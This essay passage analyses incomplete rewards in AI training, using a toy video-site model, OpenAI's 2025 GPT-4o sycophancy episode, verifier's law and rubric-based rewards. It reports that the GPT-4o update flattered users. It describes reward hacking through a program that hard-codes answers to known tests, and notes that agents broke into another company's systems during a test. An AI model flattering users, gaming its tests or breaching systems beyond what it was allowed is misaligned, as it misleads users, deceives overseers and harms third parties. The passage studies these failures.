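A goal can meet all five conditions and still be useless for training. The school district could define a reward of 1 for every former pupil who reads for pleasure at 25 and 0 for every one who doesn't. This reward is valid under the theorem, but the district would have to wait at least ten years after the lesson for the first result. The reward hypothesis concerns whether a suitable number exists, but a trainer also needs to get that number millions of times within weeks. The district would probably end up using the multiple-choice exam instead.

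### Nine units and one reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a reward covers only some of the things the designer cares about. In the model, the state of the world has several attributes, and the designer wants more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever, and each has a minimum value. The designer gives an AI system a reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that reward.

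Suppose a video site has 9 units of resources to divide between watching time, the variety of what people see, and how they feel afterwards. The owners value a division at the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on the same attribute is worth less than the one before. They base the recommendation system's reward only on watching time, because the site records that automatically.

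| Watching time (the reward) | Variety | How people feel | Value to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 5.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.65 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, so it doesn't show where the owners' gain peaks or becomes a loss. The owners gain at first because the site began with too little watching time. Their gain peaks at 3 units of each, and once watching time passes about 5.4, they are worse off than when they started.

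Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if a system settles on a final state, every attribute its reward leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the system could raise its reward by moving resources from an unrewarded attribute to a rewarded one, so it would not have settled. Similarly, a mechanic who gets a bonus for repairs may stop training his apprentice because he can use that time to do more repairs.

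In the example the loss is limited, because no attribute can fall below zero. The second theorem concerns cases where attributes can fall much further. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any level of value, however low, the system will eventually push the world to that level or below, provided that at least one unrewarded attribute can fall far enough.

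For example, suppose people can leave the site feeling much worse than when they came. Let an attribute at level *s* be worth 1 − e^−*s* to the owners, so that its value never exceeds 1 but falls faster and faster as *s* drops below zero. If variety and people's feelings can both fall to −5, the system ends with 19 units of watching time, and the total value to the owners is about −294. With 3 units of each attribute, the total would have been 2.85.

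The result depends on strong assumptions. It requires attributes to compete for resources, so it doesn't cover cases where improving one also improves another. It also requires the system to optimize the reward to the limit, while real training stops much earlier. If the owners of the site had stopped at 3 units, the incomplete reward would have worked well for them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can do better by revising the reward as the world changes. Suppose the owners reward the system for watching time and variety together, at their true value, and the system can keep people's feelings at 4. The system moves from (1, 4, 4) to (2.5, 2.5, 4), which is worth 5.16. If the owners then reward watching time and feelings while variety stays at 2.5, it moves to (3.25, 2.5, 3.25), worth 5.19. Further revisions bring the value closer to the maximum of 5.20.

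The owners can do this only if they compare the results with what they really want before each revision. The system must also be able to leave an attribute alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when there are many unmentioned attributes and nobody knows what they all are. If the designer can't assume that the system uses resources efficiently, the only choice that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately.

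### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, describes an incomplete reward. The company finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive agreeableness sycophancy.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its model's answers. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

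A calculation with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. The two tie when ratings count for a third. Someone has to choose this weight, just as an official had to choose *k* for the library's reading hour, and changing it can change which answer is preferred even if both signals stay the same.

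Before launch, OpenAI's evaluations of the update on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. In an A/B test comparing the new version with the old one, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and the company had no test for it before launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

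OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch. By the following Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI called the launch of its GPT-4o update "the wrong call". In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users' ratings of single answers don't measure whether months of flattery do them any good.

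This is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check the weights it used. But the account is believable in outline because it embarrasses the company. It fits the second step of the McNamara fallacy better than the later ones. OpenAI had no figure for sycophancy to weigh against the figures it had, but it never said that sycophancy was unimportant, and its published guidelines for its models already discouraged it.

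Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over qualitative concerns even when the metrics looked good. The second promise goes further, because a new test covers only the fault the company has just discovered. In 2020, Thomas and Uminsky had similarly advised AI developers to use several metrics, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people a system affects most.

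### Whether AI improves fastest where checking is easy

If training depends on rewards, AI should improve fastest at tasks where rewards are easy to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei proposes "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes only seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the results closely match the solutions' quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed.

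One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. At the other extreme, anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it was good for people would take years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have now solved most of them. But he also notes that hard-to-check benchmarks would have struggled to become popular. The record therefore consists mostly of checkable tasks, and it can't show that AI improved more slowly at the others. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises a related problem about METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can handle. It quotes METR's caveat that it can score all its tasks automatically, which tends to make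 them less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements. Even a dramatic trend on such tasks could overstate progress on other kinds.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) examined how much AI systems gain when a model checks its own answers or another model's. The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than for tasks where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. For example, a model that doesn't know a country's capital can't tell whether a proposed answer is right. This supports Wei's distinction between kinds of task only indirectly, because it concerns checking answers rather than the speed of progress over the years.

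*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports thousands of evaluations in which workers judged how well AI models did tasks from their jobs. On tasks that language models could plausibly help with, average success ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. Newer models improved about as much on long tasks as on short ones, and the gains seemed broad. The paper groups tasks by length and field, not by how easily a program could check them. Still, broad gains in ordinary work would be surprising if training improved performance only on tasks that programs can check.

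Tom Reed argues that AI systems which improve themselves without good feedback from outside will only appear to approach superintelligence, because they will be optimising their test scores. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity". According to MBI Deep Dives' *Automation's Asymptote*, he also points out that for most work, the text that models learn from includes writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. Coding is an exception, because programmers publish their code and the history of changes to it. Models could therefore have improved quickly at coding even if nobody had been able to check the answers automatically.

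Some tasks may seem hard to check only because early attempts are so poor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes asking successive models to write a program that reproduced an experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a simple pass-or-fail test, but counting how many of 14 requirements each attempt met showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. A trainer with only the pass-or-fail test would have had almost nothing to reward for years.

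The evidence makes it plausible that training goes faster when answers are easy to check, and the cost of judging answers by hand is a clear reason to expect this. It doesn't establish that progress is proportional to verifiability. Nobody has measured verifiability and compared it with progress across a fair sample of tasks, including those with no convenient test.

### When the checker is wrong

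A model can sometimes earn a high reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the reward depends on three tests. The model could earn the full reward by writing a program that recognises the three test lists and prints the right answer to each, even though the program can't sort any other list.

Goodhart's law describes this kind of failure, and trainers can reduce it with better tests, such as lists the model has never seen. Better measurement would not help the owners of the video site, because they already had accurate figures for watching time.

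Trainers want checkers for far more tasks than have them, since most tasks that come from real use arrive without one. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the checkers. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer, these checkers mostly erred by rejecting correct work, while the benchmark's official checkers more often accepted wrong work. Accepting wrong work is usually worse for training because it makes the model more likely to repeat that work, whereas rejecting correct work wastes some training.

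Capable AI systems may pay attention to the scoring itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test was scored.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward hacking to the economic problem of designing incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can't fully observe. One remedy researchers have discussed is limiting how hard a system optimises. In the video example, this would mean stopping the system at around 3 units of watching time. But the owners would only know where to stop if they had some other way to see what was happening to variety and people's feelings.

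### Rubrics for softer qualities

Trainers who want a model to write well or comfort a patient have no answer key. One option is a rubric, a list of specific criteria that an expert expects a good answer to meet. For a letter telling a patient that she has diabetes, a doctor might ask whether it names the condition, explains how to take the medicine, lists the symptoms that need urgent help, and avoids technical terms. A program or another AI model then checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the letter meets.

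*How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the investment firm Wing, describes companies that pay experts to write rubrics for healthcare, law and finance, then sell them to AI developers. Each rubric item has to be concrete enough for a program to check. This is good evidence that developers will pay for measures that didn't already exist. It is much weaker evidence that the measures work, especially since AI investors have reason to be hopeful about them.

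A rubric has an advantage over the 14 requirements because it can distinguish a poor attempt from a slightly better one. It also records the expert's reasons, whereas a thumbs-up records only that someone was pleased. But it still covers only some attributes. If the doctor adds "acknowledges that the news is upsetting", the model may learn to open every letter with the same sympathetic sentence. If she then requires the sentence to mention the patient's circumstances, she will get closer to what she wants, though kindness may be hard to capture however many items she writes.

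Others hope to make more of a subject strictly checkable. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model draft a legal analysis and that a formal verifier, a program that applies exact rules, accept or reject each step. This might work well for a question such as whether someone filed an appeal within 30 days. When a case depends on whether a driver took reasonable care, somebody has to decide what "reasonable" means before the verifier can apply it, and lawyers often argue about that.

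### Who chooses the end of training

People choose the reward, and in training they have to do so more explicitly than almost anywhere else. OpenAI staff decided to add the thumbs signal and chose the weights. Until someone supplies a reward, a training process cannot favour one answer over another. This is the plainest form of the ends-relativity objection, and Ellul's defenders can't avoid it by pointing out that the optimisation runs automatically.

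But choosing a reward is not quite the same as choosing an end. The people who set OpenAI's signals did not want a model that flattered users. They made several changes, each for a sensible reason, and the changes together determined the aim the model was trained towards. Even someone who had approved every change might not have recognised that aim. In this narrow respect the episode resembles a default end, because nobody had considered and accepted the aim that governed training.

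The sycophantic model didn't last, because OpenAI had a standard other than the reward to judge it by. The company's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, so its staff could call the model a failure even though users seemed to like it. The training process could not have made this judgment, because it responds to the reward and not to the reason someone chose it.

The users who pressed the buttons also contributed to this, though they were not deciding what the model should be like. A person who gives a thumbs-up to a reassuring answer about her job is judging that answer at that moment, and she may also think an assistant should tell people when they are wrong. Users' combined clicks produced a signal that favoured agreement, and OpenAI decided how much that signal would count.
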